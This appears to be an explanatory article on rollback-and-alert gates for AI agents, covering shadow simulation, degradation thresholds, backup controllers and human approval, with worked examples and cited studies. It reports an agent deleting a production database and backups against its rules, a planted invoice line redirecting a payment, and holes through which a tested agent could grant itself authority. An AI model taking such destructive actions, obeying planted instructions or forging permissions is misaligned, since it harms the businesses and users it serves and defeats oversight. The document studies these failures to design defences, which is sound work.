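# Rollback-and-alert designs for AI agents: simulation checks, degradation thresholds, backup policies and human approval

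## How a rollback-and-alert design works

In a rollback-and-alert design, software checks each of an AI agent's actions before it reaches the real world and can reverse it afterwards. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, software or machines, such as editing a database, paying an invoice or opening a valve. A gate sits between the agent and the things it acts on, and decides whether to run a proposed action, refuse it or send it to a person. The gate first tries the action in a simulation. If the simulation predicts a bad enough result, the gate refuses the action, a simpler way of running the system takes over, and a person receives an alert. "Rollback-and-alert" describes a combination of parts from control engineering, databases and software operations, and is not an established term. Engineers in those fields often use different words for the same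 thing.

An incident in April 2026 illustrates what the gate is for. PocketOS sells booking-management software to car-rental companies. In Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane says that a coding agent doing a routine job in a test environment ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and the latest backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could still recover was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. Crane says the agent broke explicit safety rules in its configuration. A gate is outside the agent, so the agent cannot bypass it by ignoring an instruction.

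### The loop

1. The agent proposes an action. It has no power to carry the action out alone; it hands the gate a request.
2. The gate copies the current state of the environment.
3. From that copy the gate runs two simulations, one with the action and one with a baseline, usually taking no action. Trying a proposed action on a copy or model of the environment, with no effect on the real one, is a shadow simulation.
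4. The gate computes the degradation, which is how much worse a chosen measure of the system becomes than under the baseline. It compares the result with the degradation threshold, the amount of forecast or observed degradation at which the gate refuses or reverses an action.
5. Beyond the threshold, the gate refuses. Otherwise an ordinary action runs, while a high-stakes one waits for human approval however good its forecast. Passing a decision from the automatic gate to a person is escalation.
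6. On refusal a backup policy takes over, a simpler and better-understood way of running the system, and a person receives an alert.
7. After an action has run, the gate watches the real measure and reverses the action if the measure falls too far.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built most of this loop for a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. A language model proposes the commands that a human operator would otherwise give when equipment fails, up to three at a time: start the standby pump, say, and lower the feed rate. In the version of the gate closest to the steps above, the software clones the plant's state and runs the clone forward for 30 minutes, once with the plan and once without it. For every monitored variable it computes a margin, the distance to the protective limit divided by that distance in normal operation. The margin is therefore 1 when all is well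 and 0 at the limit. With *m* as the smallest margin across all variables, the gate refuses a plan if

min *m* (with the plan) < min *m* (no action) − 0.2,

where each minimum runs over the 30 minutes. Suppose that doing nothing would let the worst margin sink to 0.5. A plan that takes it to 0.35 passes this test, and one that takes it to 0.25 fails.

The baseline matters because the plant is already in trouble when the agent proposes a plan, and comparing it with a healthy plant would lead the gate to reject good plans along with bad ones. The same gate also has a separate rule that rejects any plan whose forecast crosses a protective limit, even if doing nothing would cross it sooner. Another gate in the study ranks the candidate plans against no action and can approve a plan that only postpones a shutdown. The two gates can therefore give opposite results from the same 30-minute simulation.

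After a proposal is refused, the agent in *OperAItor* receives the reasons and may try again, making at most four proposals per decision. If none passes, no new command is sent, and the plant's ordinary controllers and safety interlocks keep running as the backup policy. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses a time limit instead. If the agents find no valid plan within it, a separate safety system carries out a fail-safe strategy.

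The gate has to hand over control while the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup policy can keep it within its safety limits from then on. A system can be recoverable without being able to keep producing. In four of their twenty fault scenarios, all four with lost condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no feasible recovery among the single actions they evaluated. The interlocks could still stop the plant, but the acetone was lost.

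Conditions can change while the gate is evaluating an action in step 2. The *OperAItor* benchmark avoids this problem by stopping the simulated plant's clock during each decision, which is impossible in a real plant. *Darpan* (2026), a design for testing changes to networked computing systems, adds a second check just before execution to confirm that the machine in question still has the resources and that the controller can still reach it. If either condition fails, the controller may take a fresh snapshot and choose again. This check confirms only that the action can still run, so the controller has to judge whether it is still a good idea.

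The gate can often copy software almost exactly, but it needs a model of a cooling system or a reactor. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular real system that is kept up to date with live measurements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives the example of a data centre, where moving computing work from one place to another might overload a cooling circuit and slow down a whole rack of machines. The twin forecasts this before anyone moves the work. Vyas and colleagues adopt a stricter definition, in which a twin must also send data back to the plant automatically, and a model that only receives data is a "digital shadow".

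A gate can also use written rules instead of a numerical threshold. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that runs each of an agent's requests on a shadow copy of the world and commits it only if the rules permit the result. In the paper's example, an agent that plans medical evacuations obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list with a note that mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft over. Each request is acceptable on its own, so a gate can refuse the fourth only if it keeps a record of the first three.

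### Two meanings of rollback

Rollback can mean restoring an earlier state of the environment or returning to an earlier policy. *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes the first form. When an agent reaches a bad state, the system restores a saved checkpoint and runs again from there with a revised plan. In the second form, the system puts the previous version of the agent or one of its skills back in charge. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tests this form on a robot system. The software restores the old version of a skill when performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The experimenters planted three bad versions in each of four runs. The software caught all of them in three runs but none in the fourth, because the drops in performance did not exceed the 15% threshold.

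Restoring a database doesn't prevent the same agent from repeating its mistake, and restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't repair what the newer version broke, so neither kind of rollback can replace the other.

Some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be undone. They can only be offset by a new action, called a compensating action, such as a refund for a wrong charge. A careless restore can even add to the damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that return to a checkpoint and then repeat something that has already taken effect, or regain a permission that should have lapsed. The survey also finds that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure how well it works.

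This affects which actions should wait for human approval. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats stakes and reversibility as separate questions. Its high-stakes list includes access to sensitive personal data, tasks that affect health, and changes to critical systems. Its irreversible list includes payments, messages and the deletion of data. However, deletion is reversible if a good copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach. At PocketOS, the latest copy was on the volume that the agent deleted.

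### Testing an action and testing an agent

Shadow simulation tests one action at a time for as long as the agent is in service. It is easily confused with shadow mode, which tests a whole agent before it goes into service. In shadow mode, the new agent receives live inputs and records what it would do, while the existing controller keeps making the real decisions.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), describes six stages for testing and deploying controllers of communication networks: unit tests, simulator tests, replays in a digital twin, shadow mode, a "canary" stage and full deployment. In shadow mode, the new controller's actions are never carried out, so the engineer has to compare predicted costs, subtracting the predicted cost of the existing controller's action from that of the new controller's action. A positive result means the new controller's action is predicted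 to have the higher cost. In the canary stage, the new controller handles a small region or a small class of traffic, with rollback ready. Full deployment includes alarms, human override and fallback rules.

Isolated tests can miss faults that appear on live inputs. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments with robot software upgrades in which isolated tests missed every case of unstable retrying, a fault that shows up under live timing. Shadow deployment exposed 8 such cases per run, along with 17 cases of drift from policy that the isolated tests had also missed.

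Terminology varies here too. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows in software projects, uses "staged" for previewing the changes an agent would make and "shadow evaluation" for letting the agent make real changes to a disposable target.

### One database change, from proposal to reversal

A hypothetical agent runs a company's booking service. It takes 10,000 actions a day to confirm reservations, change dates, answer customers, pay refunds and tidy the database. Ten of those actions would do harm if they ran, and nobody knows in advance which ten. A false alarm is a harmless action that the gate stops. Uptime is the share of time the agent is available to work. A gate that stopped every action would stop all ten harmful ones, but it would leave the company without a working agent.

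The agent detects that a fault in the payment page has created duplicate reservations, with two rows in the table for a single payment. It proposes to keep one reservation for each customer and date and delete the others. But some customers booked and paid for two rooms on the same night, so this would also delete valid reservations.

The gate opens a branch of the database. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated state derived from a parent state that can change independently of its parent, while the two share as much unchanged data as possible. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data platform where agents work in such branches. Opening one takes about 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases, because the platform creates a new pointer without copying the data.

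The gate runs the deletion on the branch and leaves a second branch unchanged as the baseline. The company has chosen to measure the share of payments that have a matching reservation, which is 100% on the baseline and 99.4% after the deletion. This drop of 0.6 percentage points exceeds the degradation threshold of 0.1, so the gate blocks the deletion and the live table stays unchanged.

The backup policy now takes over. It is a short set of fixed rules that accepts new bookings and forbids any change to old ones. An engineer receives an alert with the forecast attached. The agent can still propose commands, and because it was told why the last one was refused, it writes a narrower one that deletes a reservation only where two rows share one payment. The forecast shows no degradation, but the company classes any deletion of customer records as high-stakes, so the command waits until the engineer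 has read through the affected rows and approved it. In *GitLake*, approval is a merge, which applies all of a branch's changes to the live data at once. Twenty minutes have passed by then, so the gate first confirms that the rows have not changed. After the merge, the engineer puts the agent back in charge.

An hour later, a problem appears that the branch could not have shown. A partner travel site had stored one reservation number from each duplicate pair, and in many cases the agent deleted that one and kept the other. Customers who come through the partner find no booking. The share of booking look-ups that succeed drops below the threshold, which triggers the gate to reverse the deletion. *GitLake* can return a table to an earlier snapshot, but doing so here would erase the bookings made in the hour since the merge, so the gate restores only the deleted rows. Some customers have already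 received a message that they have no reservation. They get a correction and a voucher as compensating actions.

### Where engineers disagree

Engineers who would accept every step of this loop still disagree about where to focus their effort. Some would forecast first, because nobody has to repair a harm that the simulation catches. Others doubt that anyone can forecast a complicated system well enough. They would rather borrow an idea from control engineering, keeping a backup policy ready and letting the agent act freely as long as the state stays recoverable.

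Acting first and undoing mistakes later is most appealing when nearly all actions are harmless and the environment is a database, because database transactions have long supported undo. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database provider, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. The remaining option is to ask a person before anything serious happens. Sheng and colleagues build their review process around a human-approved merge, though they expect verification to become the bottleneck soon.

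Simulation, backup policies, undo and human approval can be parts of one system, as they are in the booking service. The dispute is over which part to rely on when the others fail, and who bears the delay. Simulation slightly delays every action, including the harmless ones. While a backup policy is in charge, the company goes without whatever the agent does better. Undo doesn't delay the agent, but the customer at the desk has to wait while somebody finds the booking. Approval takes up the engineer's afternoon and delays the agent for just as long.

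## The case for testing an action in simulation first

Advocates of simulation argue that it is the only automatic check that judges an action by its consequences before any harm occurs. Undoing an action begins after the harm. A backup policy keeps the system within its safety limits, but plenty of harm happens inside those limits. For example, a booking service can lose half its reservations and still be running. Written rules and permission lists act in time, but they usually apply to the command itself (its type, target and range), and a harmful command can satisfy all of them. A human reviewer also acts in time, but predicts the command's effects from memory and often in a hurry. Advocates would rather make that prediction by running a simulation and show the reviewer the result.

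Vyas and Mercangöz give a good example from a simulated acetone plant. Ten minutes into the run, a leak opened in the reflux drum, a vessel that collects condensed liquid from the top of the distillation column and feeds part of it back. In one test, the gate checked only that the agent's commands were valid, and the agent lowered the target level for the drum. The command was within the permitted range and applied to the right equipment, but it made the controller draw liquid from a drum that was already leaking. The plant shut down at about minute 23. Without the agent, it would have run until about minute 46. When the gate included a simulation, it chose a plan that cut production and raised the temperature target at the top of the column, so that the column needed less liquid back from the drum. The drum kept enough liquid to operate until the leak ended.

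Telling the agent more about the plant may not prevent bad actions, because a model can have the relevant facts and still choose wrongly. Vyas and Mercangöz took six scenarios in which the agent had failed and gave it control-loop information, an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. At best, four of twelve runs avoided a shutdown. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing more reflux, which empties the drum, while the drum was already draining. The scenarios were chosen for their difficulty, so the success rate is a poor guide to ordinary operation.

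### Three kinds of simulator

A physical model, such as the digital twin of a plant, is a set of equations for how material, heat and pressure move through equipment. The acetone plant has 113 variables, which the software normally advances in steps of a tenth of a minute. Models like this are good at predicting knock-on effects, even those nobody has written a rule for. For example, a change at the reactor can later lower the level in a drum at the other end of the plant. But the models cannot predict effects that their equations leave out. The acetone model does not include flooding of the column's trays, for instance, and Vyas and colleagues point out that a twin can test a plan only against faults that somebody has already modelled.

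A restored copy, such as the database branch in the booking example, needs no equations because it is the real software restarted from a saved state. Since it runs the same code, its forecast includes bugs, permission errors and undocumented constraints. However, it can't show effects on anything outside the snapshot. The branch left out the partner travel site, and no snapshot can include the customer who reads an email. Some environments, such as another company's website, cannot be copied at all.

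A language model can predict the effects of an action when there are no equations and no snapshot to run, such as how an unfamiliar web page will respond to a click or how a customer will take a message. Given a description of the situation and a proposed action, it writes out what would probably happen next. But neither physics nor running code constrains the prediction, so the model can describe a tank filling up while its inlet is closed, which a mass balance would rule out.

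### Thirty minutes ahead in a cloned plant

The gate in *OperAItor* that relies most on simulation is the one Vyas and Mercangöz call the digital-twin validator. It runs the same pair of 30-minute simulations as the study's margin-based gate, but treats doing nothing, labelled NO_ACTION, as a candidate plan. The cloned plant keeps its current faults but omits all events scheduled for later, including the end of those faults, so the forecast assumes that they last.

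The gate first checks whether a plan achieves a full recovery. Whatever was wrong at the moment of decision, such as an active alarm, a stopped pump or a set of abnormal readings, must return to normal and stay there for at least two minutes. The plan must also not cross a protective limit or set off a new high-priority alarm. Few plans meet this standard. In the tests where GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes, the gate accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions.

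If none of the agent's four attempts passes, the margin-based gate sends no command. The digital-twin validator instead goes back over the candidates and checks whether any is at least better than doing nothing. Each candidate *a* gets a list of five values:

E(*a*) = (trip, −*t*_trip, *N*_unmet, *f*_unsafe, *J*)

The gate compares the lists entry by entry from left to right, and the list with the lower value at the first difference wins. "Trip" is 1 if the plant shuts down within the 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. The shutdown time, *t*_trip, has a minus sign so that a later shutdown ranks better, and it matters only if there is a shutdown. *N*_unmet is the number of recovery targets still unmet. *f*_unsafe is the share of the forecast spent outside the acceptable operating region. *J* adds two statistical measures of how abnormal the readings still are, each divided by its detection limit.

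Suppose doing nothing leads to a shutdown at minute 12. Plan A postpones it to minute 25. Plan B avoids it but leaves two targets unmet. Plan C avoids it and leaves only one target unmet, but spends longer outside the acceptable region. The gate ranks the options, from best to worst, as C, B, A and no action. In this ordering, no improvement in the readings can make up for a shutdown, whereas a large enough improvement could under a weighted score. If the agent had proposed only plan A, the gate could still send it, because it delays the shutdown by 13 minutes. The software schedules another decision ten minutes after sending a partial remedy like this.

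Vyas and Mercangöz compared the twin with four other gates on 20 scenarios, ten with a single fault and ten with two or three. With no agent, 18 of the 20 end in a shutdown. The simplest gate runs any valid command. Another calls the same language model again to judge the plan from a description. The rule-based gate makes the agent file a record with each command, citing readings from a trusted log, naming the hazard and following the operating procedure. It rejects the command if the record is faulty, and it makes no predictions. The remaining gate adds the 30-minute margin test to those rules. Every combination ran once, for 500 runs in total.

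The table gives the number of shutdowns out of 20. "Repeated" means the agent could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other columns, it decided once when the fault appeared and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

| Gate | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid command | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
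| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Written rules and forecast | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

When the agent made repeated decisions, checking them in simulation cut shutdowns from nine to five across the 20 scenarios, while using a language-model judge made matters worse. In one scenario, a hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity. The unchecked agent kept cutting production and adjusting the pressure target until the column was out of balance, and the plant shut down at about minute 237, after the fault had ended. The plan selected using the twin kept the plant running. At the study's assumed prices, using the twin avoided $260,000 of a $399,000 loss across all the scenarios, compared with $179,000 for the unchecked agent. About nine-tenths of that loss is a fixed charge of $20,000 per shutdown, so the savings mostly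 reflect the number of shutdowns avoided.

In the other columns, the twin makes almost no difference. The written rules do as well as the twin or better with every model except Qwen3 8B, and adding a forecast to the rules raised the number of shutdowns in three columns and lowered it in one. Simulator error cannot explain this, because the twin was an exact clone of the plant and the plant's clock stopped while the simulation ran.

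I̶t̶ more likely comes down to the plans on offer, because a gate can only choose among what the agent proposes.

Seven scenarios, four with lost condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum, ended in a shutdown under most combinations, which probably explains the many sevens in the table. The three stronger models had few bad plans left for a forecast to catch. When a single pump failed and any valid command could run, Llama 3.2 3B did nothing, so there was no plan for a simulation to improve. Under the written rules, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in the record may have prompted the model to act, although Vyas and Mercangöz did not separate that effect from the checking.

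The fall from nine to five is the better evidence for simulation because an agent that acts every five minutes has more chances to do damage. But the repeated-decision tests also used a different method of diagnosing faults and different feedback after refusals. With one run per scenario, a gap of one or two shutdowns could be luck.

### Returning a failed plan with reasons

A simulation can also improve plans, because when a plan fails, the simulation shows why. Vyas and colleagues built their fault-control system around this. One agent picks the operating state to aim for, and another picks the commands to get there. The software simulates those commands with the fault present. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks the simulated readings against interlocks, operating limits, the time allowed for recovery and how fast valves and pumps can move. If a check fails, the software includes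 the failure in its next prompt to whichever agent has to change its answer.

The experiments tested two small OpenAI models on two simulated plants, with ten runs per fault. The simpler plant fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth. GPT-4.1-mini handled all 50 faulty runs there and never needed a correction. GPT-4o-mini handled 41. (The paper's totals of 60 and 51 appear to include ten runs without a fault.) For three of the five faults, feedback fixed every GPT-4o-mini run that needed correcting. With a worn pump, the model kept switching on the main pump when it should have stayed off, and feedback fixed 44% of the runs that needed correcting. With a faulty sensor, the model chose a bypass although the normal route still worked, and feedback fixed a third.

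The other plant is a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket, where the agent adjusts targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow. The most informative fault is a cooling valve stuck nearly shut. GPT-4.1-mini usually got its first plan wrong, but it reached a safe one in all ten runs, after about two corrections on average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs, all with its first plan, and never recovered from a wrong one within the limit of five corrections. Both models had the same simulator and kind of feedback. Explaining why a plan was rejected seems to help a model that has made a slip, but to do little for one that misunderstands the fault.

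In this test, Vyas and colleagues count a run as failed whenever the fixed fallback policy had to take over, even if it kept the plant running, so a failure does not mean that the reactor overheated. Because they report no runs with the simulation switched off, the study measures how often the loop finds an acceptable plan, not how much harm it prevents.

### Trying candidates from one checkpoint

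Restored copies work better for computer networks than for chemical plants, because a copy of a network can run the same services as the original. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) uses such a copy to plan the recovery from a break-in. A language model first infers from security alerts what the attackers did and which machines they reached. The software then replays that attack on an emulated copy of the network and compares the effects with the evidence from the incident. If they differ, the model gets one chance to revise its account. In the middle one of three test scenarios, this raised the share of predictions that included the attacker gaining administrator rights (privilege escalation) from 15% to 65%.

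Recovery then proceeds machine by machine. At each step the planning agent proposes two candidate actions and two possible continuations of each, and another agent turns them into commands. Before trying a candidate, the software restores the copy to the same checkpoint, so that no candidate inherits the effects of another. It then runs the commands and times them. The estimated cost of a candidate is the average over its continuations:

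*Q*(*a*) = (1/*M*) Σ (total running time of each continuation), with *M* = 2

A candidate's cost is infinite if any command plan in either of its continuations fails to run or runs without the intended effect. For example, a candidate whose continuations take 40 and 50 seconds has a cost of 45, but one that takes 20 seconds in one continuation and hits a failed command in the other has infinite cost and is rejected. If both candidates have infinite cost, the software commits neither and the planning attempt counts as unsuccessful.

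On a network of 33 components, the system completed the recovery in 90%, 88% and 86% of trials in the three scenarios. The best general-purpose model in each scenario, out of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, completed it in 72%, 67% and 60%. The system typically needed six actions per machine, compared with seven to fifteen for the alternatives, but its planning took 80 to 107 minutes.

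Some of that gain may not come from the rehearsals, because Gao and colleagues had also fine-tuned their models on about 68,000 security incidents. The chosen commands then ran in the same emulated network as the rehearsals, and its checks helped determine whether a trial succeeded. This gave an advantage to plans that had already passed those checks, and the experiment doesn't show how they would do on a live network.

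Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, describe a controller for environments that can be restored. It tries two continuations in a restored copy, the agent's own and an alternative, then runs the better one in the live environment. They argue that a gate should never evaluate an action in isolation, because blocking it can also do harm. For example, it may leave an invoice unpaid.

Their invoice example also shows a limit of simulation. A user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but an attacker has planted a line in the invoice that directs the money to account C. Both payments would go through equally smoothly in a restored copy, so the simulation can't show which account is right without the user's request. The controller therefore also tracks whether each piece of information came from the user or from something the agent read. In tests with planted instructions, no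 competing defence beat it on both security and task completion, although one could still be ahead on either measure alone.

### Checking a shadow copy against written rules

In their runtime-verification study, Kekatos and colleagues combine a forecast with rules to check the actions of a medical-evacuation agent. The monitor maintains a shadow copy, a small model that holds the location of each casualty record, the open channels between networks, the authorities that commanders have granted, and the planned routes and landing zones. The software checks a request's effect on this copy, then rolls the copy back before committing or refusing the request. The checks cover locations, the order of events, and the content of free text.

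A simpler gate that checked each request with no memory of earlier ones missed six of nine designed attacks and refused three of nine harmless sequences. The full gate, on its strictest setting, made no errors on either group. It also made no errors on 400 randomised variants each for medical evacuation and military supply. Kekatos and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the rules being tested, and they note that such a test favours the system.

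A larger experiment measured how the gate affects mission success. In 400 simulated evacuations, a scripted planner tried to minimise evacuation time without any knowledge of the rules on sharing records. The gate cut the share of missions that broke a rule from 77.0% to zero, and the share that delivered the record from 100% to 85.0%. The planner used the reason given for each refusal to choose its next step, trying another facility if the place was wrong or requesting authority if that was missing. Of the 308 missions with a refusal, 80.5% still ended in a permitted delivery, with a median of two extra tool calls. Failure was the correct outcome for the other 60, because they had no permitted facility within reach.

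Kekatos and colleagues also replaced the planner with a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and planted hostile instructions. The model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the gate and in none of 12 with it. The sample is small, but it shows the gate working on commands that nobody had scripted.

Kekatos and colleagues then attacked the gate itself and found two holes. Three of the tools that could place a record somewhere skipped the location check, so an agent could copy a record straight to a forbidden network. The agent could also grant itself the authority that a rule required. The researchers closed both holes, but neither was related to the quality of the forecast. Simulation protects only against actions that pass through the gate, and a forged permission can satisfy the rules even when the simulation is otherwise accurate.

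### Language models as simulators

ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate an agent's tools, so that testers could look for dangerous actions without connecting the agent to a real mailbox or bank account. WebDreamer (2024) used a language model to simulate the outcomes of actions on web pages. *DreamGuard* (2026) traces a line of work from early steps such as WebDreamer to gates for agents.

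*SafePred* (2026) is one of those gates. It screens the actions of agents that operate a computer as a person would. A language model predicts the consequences, and the estimated risk feeds into the agent's next decision. On tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark with long-term risks, the agent complied with the safety policy in 100% of cases and completed 35.0% of the tasks. Without a guard, the figures were 93.2% and 22.7%. A generic defence also reached 100% compliance, but the agent completed only 2.3% of the tasks. Prediction seems to have helped mostly by steering the agent towards safe ways to do the tasks. The gain in compliance is small. The percentages for the other guards all match fractions of 44 tasks, so the gap between 93.2% and 100% would be three tasks.

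The difference was much larger on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. Compliance rose from 54.8% with no guard to 97.6%, and completion rose from 64.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, the strongest of the guards that did not predict consequences, reached 92.9% compliance and 76.2% completion. A simulator with only 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a larger model's predictions, came close to the much bigger DeepSeek-V3.2 on compliance. Smaller simulators are useful because calling a large model before every action is expensive, which is the problem *DreamGuard* sets out to solve.

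*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) formally describes what such a simulator produces. The simulator takes the history so far, *x*, the proposed action, *a*, and the safety constraints, *P*. For each horizon *h*, it returns a judgement on whether the future state is risky, a list of the constraints that would be violated, and a written explanation. The horizon counts actions, not minutes, so *h* = 1 is the proposed action itself and *h* = 3 is two actions later. In the study, predictions extend six actions ahead on one benchmark and three on another. The output has no equivalent of the acetone plant's margin, which a gate can compare directly with a numerical threshold.

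The same study found that giving predictions a larger part in the agent's decisions did not steadily improve safety. This does not contradict *SafePred*, which compares one way of using predictions with other guards and with no guard. Similarly, in the acetone plant, adding an exact 30-minute forecast to the written rules increased the number of shutdowns more often than it reduced it. An accurate simulator does not guarantee that the agent will do less harm, so anyone who adds a forecast to a gate has to test the whole system with the forecast on and off.

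## The case for keeping a simpler backup policy ready

Designing around a backup policy simplifies what the gate has to check. In the acetone plant, the gate had to forecast where the agent's whole plan would lead. With a good backup policy, it only has to check whether the backup could still rescue the system after the agent's next action. If it could, the action runs, however odd it looks. Nobody needs to understand how the agent chose the action, because the system's safety doesn't depend on the agent choosing well. A company can even switch to a more capable agent without redoing the safety argument.

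The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory where anyone can submit a program over the internet to drive a swarm of small robots. Checking every program in advance would take the staff too long, so separate software filters the commands while the program runs, treating the program as a black box. If a command would cause a collision, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not. Most run time assurance designs instead switch to a different controller altogether.

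### The Simplex architecture

The best-known switching design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed in the 1990s. It has two controllers. The advanced controller, which would be the AI agent, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is the backup policy, and it is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the system within its limits. A decision module, the gate, monitors the system and selects which controller's command reaches the machine.

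The proof about the baseline controller holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state. The set of these states, called the recoverable set, is smaller than the set of states that are within the limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

The gate therefore has to act while the state is still recoverable. The rule for moving from the advanced controller to the baseline controller is the forward switching condition:

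switch if *f*(*x*, *u*) is outside *R*

Here *x* is the current state, *u* is the advanced controller's proposed command, *f* is a model that gives the state one decision step later, and *R* is the recoverable set. The command runs if the next state would be in *R*. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over from the current state, which is still in *R*, so the system never leaves the recoverable set.

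### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

A vehicle travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle. Its backup policy is to brake at 5 m/s² until it stops, and the gate decides every 0.1 seconds. A vehicle braking at rate *b* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so the recoverable set contains every state in which the gap to the obstacle is at least that long. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 m.

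Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the advanced controller's next command is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one more 0.1 s step. During that step the vehicle would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s. Braking at 5 m/s², it would then need 20.2²/10 = 40.8 m to stop. The total is about 42.8 m, so the backup policy must take over before the step if the gap ahead is shorter than that.

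Suppose the gap is 43 m. After the vehicle accelerates for one step, it is 40.99 m from the obstacle and moving at 20.2 m/s. If the advanced controller proposes accelerating again, the gate blocks the command because it would require a gap of more than 43 m, and the vehicle brakes, stopping about 19 cm short of the obstacle. The required gap also depends on the proposed command. At 20 m/s with a gap of 42.5 m, the gate would block acceleration but allow the vehicle to coast for one step, which requires only 42 m.

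The gate used only the gap, the speed and the braking strength, with no information about why the advanced controller commanded acceleration. But the braking figure had to be right. If a wet road cuts braking to 4 m/s², the same vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. To allow for wet roads, an engineer has to move the switching point from 42.8 m to about 53 m, which makes the backup policy take over about ten metres earlier than necessary on dry roads.

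A formula gives the recoverable set for a vehicle on a straight road. For an aircraft or a chemical reactor, engineers may be unable to find a formula, or may find one that covers only a small part of the true set. Hobbs and colleagues describe the alternative of simulating the backup policy from the state in question. A finite simulation is enough if it ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a vehicle at rest. The more of these safe end states engineers can identify in advance, the shorter the simulation can be, which gives it less time to diverge from reality.

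### Checking each plan instead of proving the backup

Sha's design requires a proof about the baseline controller, and that is often the hardest part to supply. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that a standard method exists when both the system and its limits are linear, but no direct one when they are nonlinear. Their version drops the requirement. The backup controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified, and it can even be wrong, because the gate checks each rescue plan before relying on it. At every step:

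1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one.
3. The gate simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is permanently safe. The system must stay within its limits throughout the plan, and also afterwards if the last command repeats forever.
4. An accepted plan replaces the one in the gate's memory. If the plan fails, or the check runs out of time, the gate keeps the old plan.
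5. The gate carries out the first command of the plan in its memory and saves the rest for the next step.

The vehicle's plan might be to accelerate for one step and then brake to a stop. Once the gate accepts the plan, the vehicle accelerates for 0.1 seconds and keeps the braking part in memory. If the next plan fails, the vehicle brakes.

The safety argument is a proof by induction. Before the first step, the gate holds a permanently safe plan, such as staying parked. Suppose it holds one at some step. It either keeps that plan or replaces it with another that has passed the check, so the plan in memory is still permanently safe. After that plan's first command runs, the remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state, so the gate also holds a safe plan at the next step. It therefore holds one at every step, whatever the two controllers propose. If the system is subject to disturbances,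 the check has to cover every disturbance the model allows.

This proof would also hold for a gate that rejected every new plan, but the vehicle would stay parked. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the advanced controller stays in charge at every step if its commands are always recoverable, the backup controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan. Real components don't fully meet these conditions, and the theorem doesn't cover how much control the advanced controller then loses, so that has to be measured by experiment.

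### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

In the first of two simulated case studies, robots start evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side. Any two robots must stay at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers use model predictive control, which repeatedly searches for the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, here ten steps of 0.3 seconds. The advanced controller steers the robots toward their targets, and the backup is meant to move every robot out of the circle. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately made both controllers unreliable by cutting the search short.

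In a test with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan at step 11 that made two robots' paths cross. The gate rejected it and fell back on the previous plan, which got all seven out safely. In a harder test with 12 robots, the gate rejected the proposed plan ten times and returned control whenever a new plan passed. All 12 reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

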